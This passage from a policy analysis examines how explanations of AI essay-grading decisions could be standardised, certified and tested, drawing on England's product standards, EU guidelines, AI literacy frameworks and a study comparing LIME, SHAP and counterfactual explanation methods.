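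A detailed standard could also become outdated. If a committee had required feature attributions when most automated graders used a short list of measured features, companies that now sell language models for grading would have to spend heavily to produce them or report numbers that only look like attributions.

Technical standards also face a political objection. How much explanation a school owes a student it has failed is partly a question of fairness, on which engineers have no special authority. It seems wrong to leave that question to a committee whose participants are secret.

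These are good arguments against one explanation for everyone, but they are much weaker against a standard for one audience and purpose, such as secondary pupils who want to contest a mark that counts towards a grade. The existing texts are vague partly because they are broad. ISO/IEC 12792 is for any kind of organisation, and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the planned European transparency standard as "not specific to any particular sector". A committee that wrote a standard only for these pupils could be far more precise. Parliament could still decide what pupils are entitled to and leave the committee to work out how to measure it.

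Such a standard could start by requiring providers to identify who will receive the explanation and what they will use it for, test the explanation with those people, and repeat the test after any change to the model. Auditors already check procedures of this kind under ISO/IEC 42001. But a provider can follow every step and still give a poor explanation.

It could also fix a minimum set of fields. The idea has a precedent in a 2022 project description for ISO/IEC 12792 on the AI Standards Hub's site, which suggested annexes with a "form" for particular stakeholders, each containing a selection of the standard's items. A form for a contested mark might include:

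- the mark that the software proposed, and what the teacher did before confirming it;
- the score for each criterion, with its scale and weight;
- for each criterion, the lowest score that would have earned a pass with the others unchanged;
- how much the mark varied when the software marked the same essay again;
- how to ask for a review, and by when.

With the third field, the school could not choose to mention only the 9 for language that would have earned the student a pass.

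A company whose language model marks the essay directly cannot truthfully fill in the second field, so the committee would face the same choice as French and Korean legislators. Companies on the committee would probably ask to add the words "where applicable", and those words would make the form much less useful.

The most valuable addition would be a comprehension test, which the EU already uses for medicine leaflets. A leaflet's clarity, like an explanation's, depends on the reader, so the leaflet must reflect consultations with the patients who will use it. Under the Commission's readability guideline, a test succeeds if 90 per cent of participants can find a piece of information and 90 per cent of those can show that they understand it.

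For the essay grader, a provider could give pupils the completed form and ask what mark the essay would have received with a 5 for evidence. The correct answer is 59, which is still a fail. This open question is better than asking whether the essay would have passed, because pupils can more easily guess the answer to a yes-or-no question. If 65 per cent answered that correctly, only 30 per cent might have understood the form, with half of the others guessing right.

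Pupils can understand a false explanation, so the test must also cover faithfulness. The ISO/IEC draft has terms for both. "Simulatability" is people's ability to work out the output by applying the criteria in their heads, and "behavioural accuracy" is how closely the outcomes people expect from an explanation match the system's actual decisions. A provider could therefore ask pupils to predict the marks of several altered essays and then run those essays through the grader. If the pupils' predictions vary widely, the explanation is probably unclear. If the pupils mostly agree but the grader gives different marks, the explanation is clear but inaccurate.

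This would cost money, which would be a greater burden for a small company than for a large one. The provider could test each type of explanation once per age group instead of once per student, but it would need a large sample of essays, because a language model's comments may be accurate for nine essays and misleading for the tenth.

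## Product standards, quality marks and benchmarks for educational AI

A school that wants to buy an AI essay grader can't first test the grader's explanations on several hundred pupils. It can check whether the grader meets a product standard or has a quality mark, and look for contract terms that hold the vendor to its promises. It can also look up results on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems. These mostly help a school judge whether a product is safe for children and protects their data, and are much less useful for judging whether a pupil could find out why she failed.

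### England's product standards

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025) sets safety standards for companies that sell to schools and colleges in England. The department extended the standards in January 2026. The supplier that deals with the school is responsible for assuring that the product meets them, even if part of the work falls to a company further up the supply chain, such as the developer of the language model that a grader runs on.

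The table lists all 13 headings and shows which ones apply to a grader that only teachers use.

| Heading | What is expected | Teacher-only grader | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Say whom the product is for; support claims with evidence | Yes | Disclosure |
| Educational use cases | Name the intended uses, such as marking | Yes | Disclosure |
| Filtering | Block harmful content throughout a conversation | No | Safety |
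| Monitoring and reporting | Log prompts and responses; alert staff; tell pupils why content was blocked | No | Monitoring, some explanation |
| Security | Resist tampering; test new versions | Yes | Safety |
| Privacy and data protection | Give age-appropriate privacy notices; assess risks | Yes | Privacy |
| Intellectual property | Get permission before using pupils' work commercially | Yes | Ownership |
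| Design and testing | Test with varied users; perform consistently | Yes | Safety and reliability |
| Governance | Assess risks; handle complaints; make decision-making understandable | Yes | Accountability, perhaps explanation |
| Cognitive development | Give hints before solutions; report when pupils hand over their thinking | No | Learning and monitoring |
| Emotional and social development | Avoid imitating a person; limit usage; flag dependence | No | Safety and monitoring |
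| Mental health | Detect distress; direct pupils to human help | No | Safety and monitoring |
| Manipulation | Avoid flattery, deception and unjustified confidence | Yes | Safety |

The logging requirement does not cover grading tools that only teachers use, although a log of what the model received and returned would be useful when a pupil challenges her mark. A tool that sends comments straight to pupils probably counts as learner-facing, so it would have to keep a log.

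The only explicit duty to give pupils a reason applies to blocked content, and no heading requires a reason for a mark. If a product blocks a pupil's question about a war, for example, it should immediately tell the pupil why, in language suited to their age.

The governance section comes closer to requiring explainability. The Department for Education wants a product's "decision-making processes" to be "understandable and accessible to government agencies and users". On a generous reading, this rules out an AI grader whose marks nobody can understand. But the section's specific expectations are a risk assessment, a complaints procedure for safety issues, and published policies on AI safety decisions. A company could meet all of these without explaining a single mark. The standards also refer to the UK GDPR's duty to provide information about the "logic involved" in automated decisions, but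 that duty already exists in law.

A teacher might have a stronger case under the heading on manipulation, which covers deceiving or misleading the user. If a language model produces made-up reasons for a mark, the teacher who reads them has been misled. The vendor would reply that the heading is about manipulative strategies and that an inaccurate comment is just an error. The ban on unjustified confidence is easier to apply, because a grader whose marks vary from run to run shouldn't present any of them as certain.

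The 2026 additions also introduce new automated judgements about pupils. Products should report "cognitive offloading", where a pupil gets the system to think for her, and pasting text into an answer box counts as a sign of it. If a pupil drafts her answers in a word processor and pastes them in, the product could report to her teacher that she is avoiding work. The standards don't require anyone to tell her what triggered the flag.

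Reports on pupils' emotional engagement should describe the nature of what a pupil shared without directly disclosing the content. This protects the pupil's privacy, but a teacher may struggle to tell a worrying disclosure from a passing remark. Some loss of explanation seems acceptable here, though the report could at least include how often and when the pupil raised a subject.

### Who checks that a product meets them

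So far, it is mostly vendors who assess whether their products meet the standards. Teachmate (2026), whose teaching platform reaches 2,300 schools, published a table of how it meets each standard. Two of its executives had helped the department develop the standards. 2Simple's *Purple Mash AI Alignment with DfE Generative AI* marks three of the headings both "Aligned" and "Not applicable". Its governance entry reads "Comprehensive risk assessments, transparent policies, and clear compliance mechanisms." These claims may all be true, but a school can't check them from a table. When the new standards came out, Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, suspected that many tools in schools would not yet meet them.

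The EDDS Institute criticised this reliance on vendors' own statements in written evidence to the UK Parliament's Education Committee. It had audited ten widely used platforms between September and December 2025, comparing their documents with how the systems behaved. Companies typically offered policies as evidence of compliance, and in several cases could not show that they had completed a data-protection assessment or tested their security. Most systems gave no clear information about how they generated outputs or made decisions.

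The EDDS Institute promotes independent verification and used its own framework for the audits, so its conclusion that schools need independent audits is unsurprising. It also kept the vendors anonymous and gave no count for most of its findings. I would not use ten platforms to estimate how common these failures are, but the reliance on self-declaration is easy to confirm from the vendors' websites.

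The government is now planning its own certification scheme for educational technology. It had earlier rejected schools bill amendments that would have set clear standards for classroom technology, according to the 5Rights Foundation's *UK government declines to introduce edtech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked*. *Ministers plan 'ed tech certification scheme'* (Kenney, 2026) reports that a government-funded pilot then found schools had a "persistent challenge" in working out which products met their needs. In November 2026 the department opened a consultation on the scheme. *Ed tech certification scheme* (Lucas, 2026) reports that the department would run the scheme itself and might legally require companies to take part if few join.

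The proposed scheme focuses on safety. Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026) lists AI tutoring tools, platforms for special educational needs and schools' management information systems among the products it covers. A certificate limited to safety could leave a pupil with a disputed mark slightly worse off, because the school might take it as government approval of the grading tool in general. The department could avoid this by adding an explanation requirement for products that mark pupils' work, a use its standards already list separately.

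### Quality marks and contract terms

Existing quality marks tend to be narrow. The UK Safer Internet Centre accredits filtering systems after assessing their providers against set standards. Powell stresses in *School Issued Devices Should Not Rely on Filtering Alone* that this accreditation is not a guarantee and doesn't cover monitoring. The Digital Futures Commission, a research project on children's lives online, proposed ten certification criteria for all educational technology in schools. Atabey, Livingstone and Pothong explain in *How do our EdTech Certification criteria emerge from our work* that the first is full compliance with the UK's data-protection code for children's services.

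In the United States, the membership body 1EdTech has a rubric on generative AI that suppliers complete themselves. Digital Promise, a nonprofit, certifies products using evidence that developers submit. The EDSAFE AI Alliance has a broader framework covering safety, accountability, fairness and transparency, and efficacy. A supplier's own answers can show that an AI grader displays reasons with each mark, but not that those reasons reflect how the system decided the mark.

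Contracts can bind a vendor more tightly than a quality mark can. In September 2026 Microsoft agreed to ten safety and privacy principles, drawn up by the American Federation of Teachers, which school districts can add to their existing Microsoft contracts. The main terms, according to Keierleber's *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools*, bar Microsoft from training AI models on student or teacher data and from offering chatbots designed to create emotional attachment, and require it to report data breaches within 72 hours. If Microsoft breaks the terms, a district can end the contract and seek damages. About two dozen districts have expressed interest, and Anthropic has adopted the same principles.

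On 2 December Microsoft also published a plain-language guide for parents on how schools use its AI tools. This transparency is useful, but parents will not learn from the guide why a tool gave their child a low reading score. Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who campaigned for a moratorium on AI in the city's classrooms, called the standards "a giant nothingburger" because they did not adequately address children's well-being and learning. Amelia Vance, a student privacy lawyer, pointed out that the standards are far from the industry's first such effort.

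The mechanism is promising, though the critics are right that these terms leave a lot out. A district could use the same kind of contract to require a score for each criterion with every mark and access to the grader for testing. Houston's school district had no access to the calculations behind its teachers' scores. But the district would hold these rights, so a family would have to persuade it to use them.

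### Benchmarks test a different kind of explanation

Most benchmarks for educational AI measure whether a model answers questions correctly or tutors well, according to *AlriskEval-edu Demo* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026). Their own work tests explanations, but only of school subjects.

The dataset contains 1,639 explanations for 170 school questions. Each question has one explanation from a human teacher and others from an AI model playing six types of teacher: exemplary, rambling, concise, inaccurate, overly advanced and sarcastic. The researchers labelled each explanation according to whether it has any of five faults. They derived the labels semi-automatically from the faults each type of teacher was meant to show, and two experienced teachers reviewed about 30 per cent of the dataset.

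The researchers then compared GPT-5.5 with Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model that they had trained on the dataset. The table shows each model's mean absolute error in detecting the faults, where 0 is perfect.

| Fault | GPT-5.5 | Trained Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 0.051 | 0.057 |
| Lack of depth or completeness | 0.228 | 0.023 |
| Lack of focus | 0.037 | 0.017 |
| Wrong level for the pupil | 0.031 | 0.001 |
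| Ideological bias | 0.013 | 0.006 |

A school could run the smaller model on its own computers, which keeps pupils' data in the building. But the model's lead may come partly from familiarity with the test. The researchers tested it only on questions it had not trained on, but its training data included the same six types of teacher answering other questions. It could have learned to recognise the rambling teacher's style without becoming good at identifying rambling in general.

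Even a perfect score here would not help the pupil with the failed essay. An explanation of photosynthesis has to match the biology, but an accurate explanation of a mark has to match what the grader did. Suppose the grader comments, "You cite one source, and a persuasive essay needs several." The comment is factually sound, focused, unbiased and suitable for a 15-year-old, so it could pass all five checks even though the grader might have lowered the mark because the essay was short.

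The same gap affects the evaluators, which give a reason for each fault they detect. Irigoyen and colleagues score these reasons by their similarity to reference texts, not by their faithfulness. (Experiments that do test explanations of decisions are a separate line of research.)

### Explanation records for AI-written questions

*Explainability and Certification of AI-Generated Educational Assessments* (Yaacoub, Assaghir and Kar, 2026) proposes attaching a record to every exam question that an AI model writes. The record includes the model version, the prompt, the date, the model's account of what kind of thinking the question requires, and any changes by human reviewers. A second model independently estimates the kind of thinking required, from recall to analysis and evaluation, and highlights the words that influenced its estimate.

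The system then sorts the questions into green, yellow and red. Green questions go straight into the question bank if the second model is at least 90 per cent confident, the account is complete, the highlighted words fit and there are no ethical concerns. Yellow ones go to an instructor, and the system rejects or rewrites red ones. In a trial with 500 computer science questions, 198 were green, 215 yellow and 87 red. Instructors reviewed 100 of the yellow questions and approved 38 unchanged, approved 41 after small edits and rejected 21. With the records, a review took about 44 seconds instead of 64.

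The trial did not measure whether the faster reviews were as careful, so it does not show that they were an improvement. The conditions for green do not directly check whether the answer marked as correct is right. The system did catch some wrong answers, which were common among the red questions. But instructors reviewed only the yellow questions, so the number of errors that entered the question bank is unknown.

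These records show why a question is in an exam, not why a student got a particular mark, but the format would also work well for marks. If a school kept the grading model's version, its instructions and the teacher's changes with every mark, an independent expert could later run the model on the essay again and test the explanation for the mark. At the moment, a vendor may have replaced the model by the time a student appeals.

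### What a full assessment would have to join

A school choosing a grader needs several kinds of evidence, and at present it would have to collect them from different places.

| Evidence | Question for the school | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Learning effect | Do pupils learn more? | A pilot testbed in England |
| Accuracy | Do marks agree with careful human marking, and with each other on repeated runs? | Research comparisons; a general expectation of consistent performance |
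| Fairness | Are errors more common for some groups? | Equality law; an expectation of testing with varied users |
| Explanation | Can pupils understand it, and is it faithful? | Research methods, but no requirement in England's standards |
| Re-approval | Which updates require new tests? | Safety tests of new versions; EU rules on substantial modifications |

The Department for Education's *Expression of Interest* invited schools to join a testbed pilot with more than £1 million in funding. The pilot tests whether products improve teaching and learning or reduce workload.

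Separate checks can miss problems that arise between them, especially after an update. Suppose the vendor of the essay grader changes the weights, so that evidence now counts three times and argument twice. A student with average scores of 6 still gets 66, and overall agreement with human markers might barely change. But the student with 5, 3 and 4 now gets 53 instead of 55. The school had told her that a 7 for argument would earn a pass, but with the new weights a 7 would give her only 57, and she would need a 9. A safety test would not detect any of this, so the explanations also have to be retested after an update.

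Biranchi Poudyal, a doctoral researcher, argues in Internet Policy Review's *University AI updates need renewed academic approval* that universities should reconsider a tool when an update changes its role. In Poudyal's example, a university approves a tool for drafting feedback, and an update then lets it propose grades and upload them once the lecturer clicks "Confirm". Poudyal also calls for a review when an update changes the tool's part in misconduct cases or the point at which a person steps in. These criteria are sensible, but the new weights in the essay grader would not clearly meet any of them, because the grader's purpose and the teacher's role stay the same.

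The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification of a high-risk system, except for certain changes that the provider planned and documented in advance. The Act therefore outlines when a system must be reassessed, but it does not solve the problem of vendors checking their own products, because providers of educational AI systems carry out the assessment themselves.

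The main practical objection to a full assessment is that it takes too long. A good trial of learning effects may take a school year, and by then the vendor may have replaced the model twice. But a certifier would not have to repeat every test after every update. It could keep a secret set of several hundred essays, with human marks and altered versions, and test each new release on them within days. This would show whether marks had shifted, whether some groups had lost out and whether the explanations still predicted how the AI grader behaved. The certifier would need to run tests with pupils only when the form of the explanation changed, and a new learning trial only when the product did something substantially different. One national certifier could do this for thousands of schools, few of which could afford to do it alone.

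## How guidelines on AI literacy and ethics are drafted, and what they say about explanation

No certifier yet checks whether an AI grader's explanations are true, so teachers have to do much of the judging. Several public bodies have published advice to help them, some on choosing and using AI tools and some on what pupils should learn about AI. Working groups of teachers, researchers and officials draft most of these texts, and schools are usually not legally required to follow them.

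### The Hub's report on explainable AI

The report by Bellas and colleagues for the European Digital Education Hub deals with explanations more directly than most. According to CIEDix (2025), a Galician centre for educational innovation whose adviser took part, 34 professionals from across Europe worked on it between September and December 2024, in 13 online meetings and a workshop in Brussels. The report came out the following spring with 27 named authors. They prepared it for the European Commission, but a disclaimer states that the views are theirs alone.

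The group invented three cases for the legal chapter, on automated grading, tutoring and AI-text detection, because few tested examples are publicly documented. Its advice on those uses is therefore based more on reasoning about likely problems than on trials in schools.

The most practical part is a "minimal set" of features that an explanation should have. The table applies it to the failed essay.

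| Feature | What the report expects | For the failed essay |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Plain language, with more detail for those who want it | "Compared with the average student, you lost most marks on evidence", and the calculation on request |
| Relevance | A link to the context and a practical next step | The scores that would have earned a pass |
| Specificity | The data and kind of model used, with limits and uncertainty | The three criteria, and how much marks vary between runs |
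| Traceability | Who is responsible, and a log for audits | A contact at the school, and a record of the scores |
| Consistency | Similar explanations for similar cases, without contradictions | The same account for anyone else with 5, 3 and 4 |

A student who received all this could contest her mark. The list omits faithfulness, though, so a comment could have most of these features and still misdescribe how a language model reached the mark. A good log might help an auditor notice the error, and Bellas and colleagues warn elsewhere against misrepresenting how a system works. But they also recommend the list to schools that need to judge an explanation quickly, and a teacher who used it that way could approve a false one.

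Under the guidelines, vendors should disclose a system's data, model, development process, limits and purpose, and design explanations together with teachers. They should also weigh accuracy against interpretability, since simpler models are easier to understand but often perform worse on complex tasks.

A teacher who uses an automated grader should check its results against her own judgement. She should also tell students which factors counted, including the marking criteria and their weightings. As with the French list, she can tell them this for the essay formula but not for a language model that marks the essay directly.

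The report's chapter on teachers' skills ends with a table of recommended actions for educators, school leaders and policy-makers, but none for developers. Under these recommendations, teachers should watch for inaccurate or biased content, and school leaders should select tools that follow the principles of explainable AI. Both tasks would be much easier if vendors had to provide evidence about their tools' explanations.

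### The proposal for an explainability score

The Brussels workshop brought together 31 experts, some of them members of the working group, on 17 and 18 October 2024. According to the European Digital Education Hub's *Insights from the community workshop on explainable AI in education*, they proposed an "explainability score" to help teachers choose AI tools. They also suggested adapting SELFIE, the EU's self-assessment questionnaire on digital technology in schools, to measure AI transparency.

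A score would save teachers a lot of work, but its value would depend on what it measured. If a product earned a point for each feature in the minimal set, a grader that gave made-up reasons could score well, while one with a readable formula might lose points for dry language. A single number would also hide differences between audiences, because a tool can provide good explanations to teachers and none to pupils. Separate scores for whether pupils understand an explanation and whether it reflects how the tool reached its result would be more informative, but they would require testing.

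Adapting SELFIE would be cheaper but less reliable, because a questionnaire measures how well teachers think they understand a tool. A teacher who finds a language model's comments convincing would probably call the tool transparent.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the ethical use of artificial intelligence and data in teaching* (2026) include neither idea, although they are an obvious place for both. They list the Hub's report as further reading. They also recommend SELFIE for Teachers, which covers how teachers use AI but measures teachers' skills rather than the transparency of AI tools.

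There has been more progress on AI literacy, which the workshop also called for. The Commission and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that runs the PISA tests of 15-year-olds, published a draft AI literacy framework in May 2025. The Hub's report had come out only shortly before, so work on the framework was probably already well advanced by then.

### The Commission's questions for teachers

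An expert group wrote the first edition of the Commission's guidelines in 2022. For the revision, the Hub convened a working group of 20 people. Four of them were also authors of the Hub's report, and a fifth author sat on the steering group, so the working group is unlikely to have overlooked the idea of a score. ETUCE, a federation of teachers' unions, also contributed, according to its *European Commission publishes new Digital Education Guidelines* (2026). The foreword lists teachers, school leaders, public authorities, researchers and providers of educational AI among the experts, but not pupils or parents.

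The guidelines are not binding. They consist largely of questions under eight headings, including "Transparency and explainability". A teacher should ask whether she understands why a tool makes a recommendation and why one student gets a particular activity and another does not. The school should ask whether the provider has documented the tool's decision logic and who deals with outputs that nobody can interpret. It should also ask whether it has procedures to explain AI-supported decisions to students and parents in non-technical language.

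A school with such procedures would give students much of what they need. But the European Commission notes that answering "no" does not necessarily rule out a tool and may just mean that the school should seek clarification or add safeguards. A school could therefore answer "no" to the question about explaining decisions, write to the vendor, and keep using the tool while it waits for a reply.

The guidelines also apply the questions to 11 scenarios, highlighting five for each. In one, a school tries generative AI that helps teachers score essays. The highlighted questions are whether the suggestions make pedagogical sense, whether the teacher can spot a mistake, what data the tool collects, whether the school can restrict it, and whether anyone has tested the tool for bias. The question about whether teachers understand why a tool recommends something is highlighted for lesson planning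 and study guidance, but not for essay scoring. No scenario highlights the question about procedures for explaining decisions to students.

The selection is only illustrative, and the Commission tells schools that they can consider every question in each case. But a busy head teacher is likely to start with the scenario that matches her school, and the one on essay marking includes nothing about explaining a mark to the student. The questions under "Accountability" cover responsibilities, feedback and complaints by teachers, but not how a student can contest a result.

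### What pupils should learn about AI

The final version of the AI literacy framework came out on 18 June 2026. CodeAI (formerly Code.org) and international experts supported the work. Romano (2026) writes in *AILit Framework* that the framework is based on a review of earlier ones, an analysis of curricula, and consultations.

Rowe (2026), in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, reports that more than 2,000 people from over 100 countries gave feedback on the draft. Pupils are not among the groups Rowe lists. Much of the feedback may have been shallow. The European Commission's *Empowering learners for the age of AI* (2025) told respondents that the online survey would take five to seven minutes, which is enough time to point out a missing topic but not to find out whether a lesson works.

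The final text has 19 competences, down from 22 in the draft, grouped into engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it. Each now has classroom examples and expectations at basic, intermediate and advanced levels. The OECD's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* describes AI literacy as including the ability to understand how AI systems work and to "critically evaluate their outputs".

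This could help the student with the failed essay, because a language model's paragraph about her mark is itself an output. If she has learned that these models can produce fluent but false text, she has good reason to ask whether the paragraph describes what the grader did.

But much of the framework treats pupils as people who choose to use AI. Rowe stresses that they should learn when not to use it and that refusing can be a responsible choice. The student with the failed essay never chose the grader and probably cannot refuse it. *Your AILit Framework is Here!* (Rostan, 2026), a summary Rostan drafted with AI agents, lists some competences closer to her situation, including analysing how AI can amplify social biases and evaluating systems against defined criteria. These would help her criticise the grader but would not give her access to her scores.

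The framework is voluntary, but it may influence what schools teach. In 2029 PISA will test media and AI literacy for the first time, and the European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* presents the framework as a complement to that test. A PISA task that asked pupils to find the flaw in the reasons given for an automated decision would encourage schools to teach this skill.

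UNESCO published two AI competency frameworks in 2024, one for students with 12 competencies in four areas and one for teachers with 15 in five. Both cover ethics as well as technical knowledge, and are advice to governments that design curricula and teacher training. They prepare people to ask questions about AI but do not require schools or vendors to answer. The same is true of the Commission and OECD framework, which drew on them.

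### The Council of Europe and Australia

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, has gone further with a general treaty on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. Chumachenko and colleagues classify the treaty as binding and include education authorities in its scope. Countries that join must ensure that people can get enough information to contest decisions made or substantially informed by AI systems that significantly affect human rights.

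This test is based on what the student needs. A statement that the grader "gave each criterion appropriate weight" would fail it. But the treaty binds states and leaves them considerable freedom in how they carry it out, so the student would usually need a national law before she could demand anything from her school.

A national task force with members from governments and the different school sectors drafted Australia's *Framework for Generative AI in Schools*, which the country's education ministers approved in 2023. Under the framework, vendors should ensure that users broadly understand a tool's methods and potential biases. People affected by a tool should be able to question its outputs and the decisions based on them.

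Australia expects vendors to explain their tools, whereas the Commission mostly gives teachers questions to ask. The Australian text is only guidance, and the broad understanding of a tool's methods that it asks for is a global explanation, which a vendor could provide with a leaflet about how language models work. The chance to question a particular decision is more valuable to a student, though knowing her scores would help her question it.

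### What studies of many policies have counted

Researchers have coded many such texts to see what they cover. Chumachenko and colleagues compared international texts dating back to 2018 and coded each on ten dimensions, such as teacher training, data governance and procurement. They also recorded each text's legal force, which ranged from UNESCO's non-binding guidance to the EU's AI Act.

Their codebook combines transparency and accountability in one dimension, and a text could count towards it by asking schools only to disclose that they use AI. The broad agreement they found on this dimension therefore does not show how many texts call for an explanation of an individual decision. They also cite an OECD review that found most countries still relied on non-binding guidance for generative AI in schools in 2024.

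*Testing the applicability of a governance checklist* (2025) used a more detailed method to study Italian universities. Researchers searched the websites of all 100 legally recognised universities in Italy and found 13 with a public AI policy. They added the University of Naples Federico II, which had none, to check that the method would give it a low score. Four coders then applied a 27-item checklist based on the EU's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI, scoring each item from 0 for no evidence to 3 for documented implementation.

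The universities' overall scores ranged from 0 to about 60 out of 100. Their average was highest for social well-being, at 52, and lowest for technical robustness and safety, at 20. The universities often committed themselves to explainability but rarely specified how a system should communicate its uncertainty or adapt to what people know, so a student couldn't tell from such a policy what explanation she would receive if she asked for one.

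These scores measure only what universities publish. A university could explain every mark carefully without having a policy, or have an excellent policy that nobody follows. The scoring also required judgement, though the coders agreed closely on the whole, and most disagreements were between neighbouring scores, such as whether a vague promise deserved a 1 or a 2.

Counting provisions can also make weak rules look strong, because a detailed recommendation and an enforceable duty can describe the same conduct. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), which compares general AI policy in eight jurisdictions, therefore records legal force separately. If a study gave a point to every text that mentions explainability, the Hub's report would score at least as well as Article 86 of the AI Act, although only Article 86 could help a student in court.

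None of these three studies reports how many texts require an individual explanation, how many require that explanation to be faithful, or how many let a student enforce the requirement. A study that did so would be more useful for understanding explainability.

### How the 2026 Omnibus softened the literacy duty

AI literacy is also a legal duty in the EU under Article 4 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025. The article covers AI systems in general, not just high-risk ones, so it applies to tutoring programs and AI-text detectors, which the Commission's draft guidelines mostly do not classify as high-risk.

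The original article required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Chumachenko and colleagues thought this suited schools because teachers need to be able to use AI well. The Omnibus, which the EU published on 24 July 2026, changed the wording. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, organisations must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but do not have to guarantee a specific level for any individual. The Commission and member states will issue guidance with practical examples.

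Suppose a school buys an AI-text detector and gives its teachers an hour of online training. Afterwards, half of them still believe that a score of 84 per cent means an 84 per cent chance that the student cheated. Under the old wording, an authority could have argued that the teachers' AI literacy was still insufficient and that the school could have done more. The school can now reply that it supported its teachers' literacy, as the new wording requires, and didn't have to guarantee the result.

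The original duty also required only best efforts, so the legal change is limited, but it removes the standard for measuring those efforts. The change matters less for high-risk grading systems, because from December 2027 Article 26 will separately require schools to assign oversight to competent people. For detectors and tutoring programs outside the high-risk list, Article 4 may be the only provision of the Act that concerns whether teachers understand the output.

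Article 4 never required schools to train students. The Act's definition of AI literacy includes people affected by AI systems, but the duty covers only staff and others who use a system on an organisation's behalf.

The Commission published its guidelines for teachers in March, four months before the Omnibus. They still describe the old duty and give the old start date for the high-risk rules, August 2026.

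### Whether literacy helps students or burdens them

Bellas and colleagues argue that most people do not know what to ask an AI system and lack the training to understand its explanations. The example of the failed essay supports their argument. A student who knows nothing about attributions or counterfactuals would probably not ask what she is being compared with when she gets −6 for evidence, or whether a smaller improvement than a 9 for language would have earned a pass. Even an accurate explanation could therefore mislead her.

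AI literacy can also improve the tools that schools buy. If enough teachers ask a vendor how its grading software produces a score, the vendor has a commercial reason to work that out.

The objection is that training teachers to evaluate AI tools transfers that work to the people with the least power to do it. The European Commission observes that, with general-purpose AI, the task of judging whether a tool suits education is shifting from developers to teachers. Its guidelines help teachers with that task rather than return it to developers. Suppose that 2,000 schools use the same essay grader and a teacher in each spends five hours checking it. Together they spend 10,000 hours, but they still cannot test whether its explanations are faithful because they have no access to the model. The vendor does have access and could run one proper test for all the schools.

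Expertise also does not help much when an institution refuses to answer. The French researchers who asked about 14 algorithms knew which legal rights to cite, and they obtained one disclosure. A 16-year-old who has taken a good AI literacy course is unlikely to do better. If appeals depend on knowing what to ask, pupils with well-informed parents will win more often.

The objection is convincing when literacy replaces duties on vendors and schools. It is much weaker when people are taught to read explanations they already have a right to receive, since even a faithful explanation is useless to someone who can't follow it. Vendors are best placed to show that an explanation is faithful, and schools are best placed to make sure students receive it. It is then reasonable for education to teach students how to interpret it.

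Bellas and colleagues suggest an activity in which pupils learning English study a grammar tool's corrections and work out why it made them. If the tool changes "he go" to "he goes", a pupil will probably answer that the third person singular needs an "s". That is a good reason for the correction, but a tool built on a language model may not have applied any such rule. The exercise teaches grammar well, but if the teacher stops there, pupils also learn to accept a plausible reason as an account of how the tool produced the correction.

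Another of their activities avoids this problem. Pupils train a simple image classifier with 100 pictures of apples but only 10 of bananas and oranges, then train it again with balanced data and compare the results. Changing the training data lets them test why the first classifier does poorly on bananas instead of guessing. A teacher could do something similar with an essay grader by asking pupils to predict how the mark will change when they add a source to an essay, then running the revised essay through the grader.

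## Testing explanations: do methods agree, and do students and teachers benefit?

Several methods for explaining AI systems change the inputs and record what happens to the output. In *Evaluating the Explainers*, Swamy, Krco and colleagues (2022) applied five such methods to the same predictions about students in online courses. The features identified as important depended more on the method than on the course. This is a problem for any law that requires a university to give reasons for a decision.

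### Three ways to explain the same essay

LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs them through the AI system and fits a simple model, such as a weighted sum, to the results. The copies closest to the original count most. For the student with the failed essay, LIME would run the grader on scores close to her 5, 3 and 4, recover its weights of 3, 2 and 1, and rank argument as the most important criterion.

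SHAP replaces some of the student's inputs with values from other students and estimates how far each of her own inputs moves the output from the average. The attributions worked out earlier were −3, −6 and −2, so SHAP would rank evidence first.

DiCE generates counterfactuals by searching for the smallest change that would alter the result, such as scoring two more points for argument. CEM, a related method, looks for what must be absent for the result to stay the same.

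LIME and SHAP therefore give different rankings for a formula with three terms, although both describe it correctly. LIME measures how strongly the mark responds to a small change in each score, while SHAP measures how much each score contributed to the gap between her mark and the average. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, from 1 if the order is the same to −1 if it is reversed. For these two rankings it is 0.5.

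### Five courses, five methods

Swamy and colleagues used data from five online courses that EPFL, a Swiss university, ran between 2013 and 2015. Two were versions of a course on digital signal processing, and the others covered geomatics, African cities and microcontrollers. They first removed students whose grades in the first two weeks already made failure almost certain, which left 19,805 of the original 75,992.

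For each course, the researchers trained a neural network to predict which students would pass. Its inputs were 42 weekly measures of each student's behaviour, such as time spent on problems, the share of videos watched and the regularity of study. The networks' balanced accuracy, which gives passing and failing students equal weight, was above 90 per cent in every course.

The researchers then explained the predictions for 100 students per course, half of whom had failed. A larger sample was impractical because the counterfactual methods took about 30 minutes per student. The five methods were LIME, two versions of SHAP, DiCE and CEM. The researchers converted each method's output into importance scores from 0 to 1.

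They used rank correlation to compare the order these scores gave the features, and Jensen–Shannon distance to compare the scores themselves. They also used principal component analysis to reduce each set of scores to two numbers, and plotted each combination of method and course as a point. The points clustered by method, whereas the points for one course should have been close together if the explanations mainly reflected what mattered in each course.

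The two versions of SHAP gave very similar results, as expected, and DiCE was fairly close to them. LIME differed most from the others. In the first signal-processing course, LIME placed all the importance on the second half of the course, whereas CEM also picked out behaviour in week 1. The methods overlapped somewhat. The lists of the top five features from each of the five methods contained 13 different features in total, out of a possible 25.

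The methods may disagree more than these figures suggest. The researchers ignored whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction, so two methods could appear to agree that watching videos mattered even if it raised the prediction according to one and lowered it according to the other.

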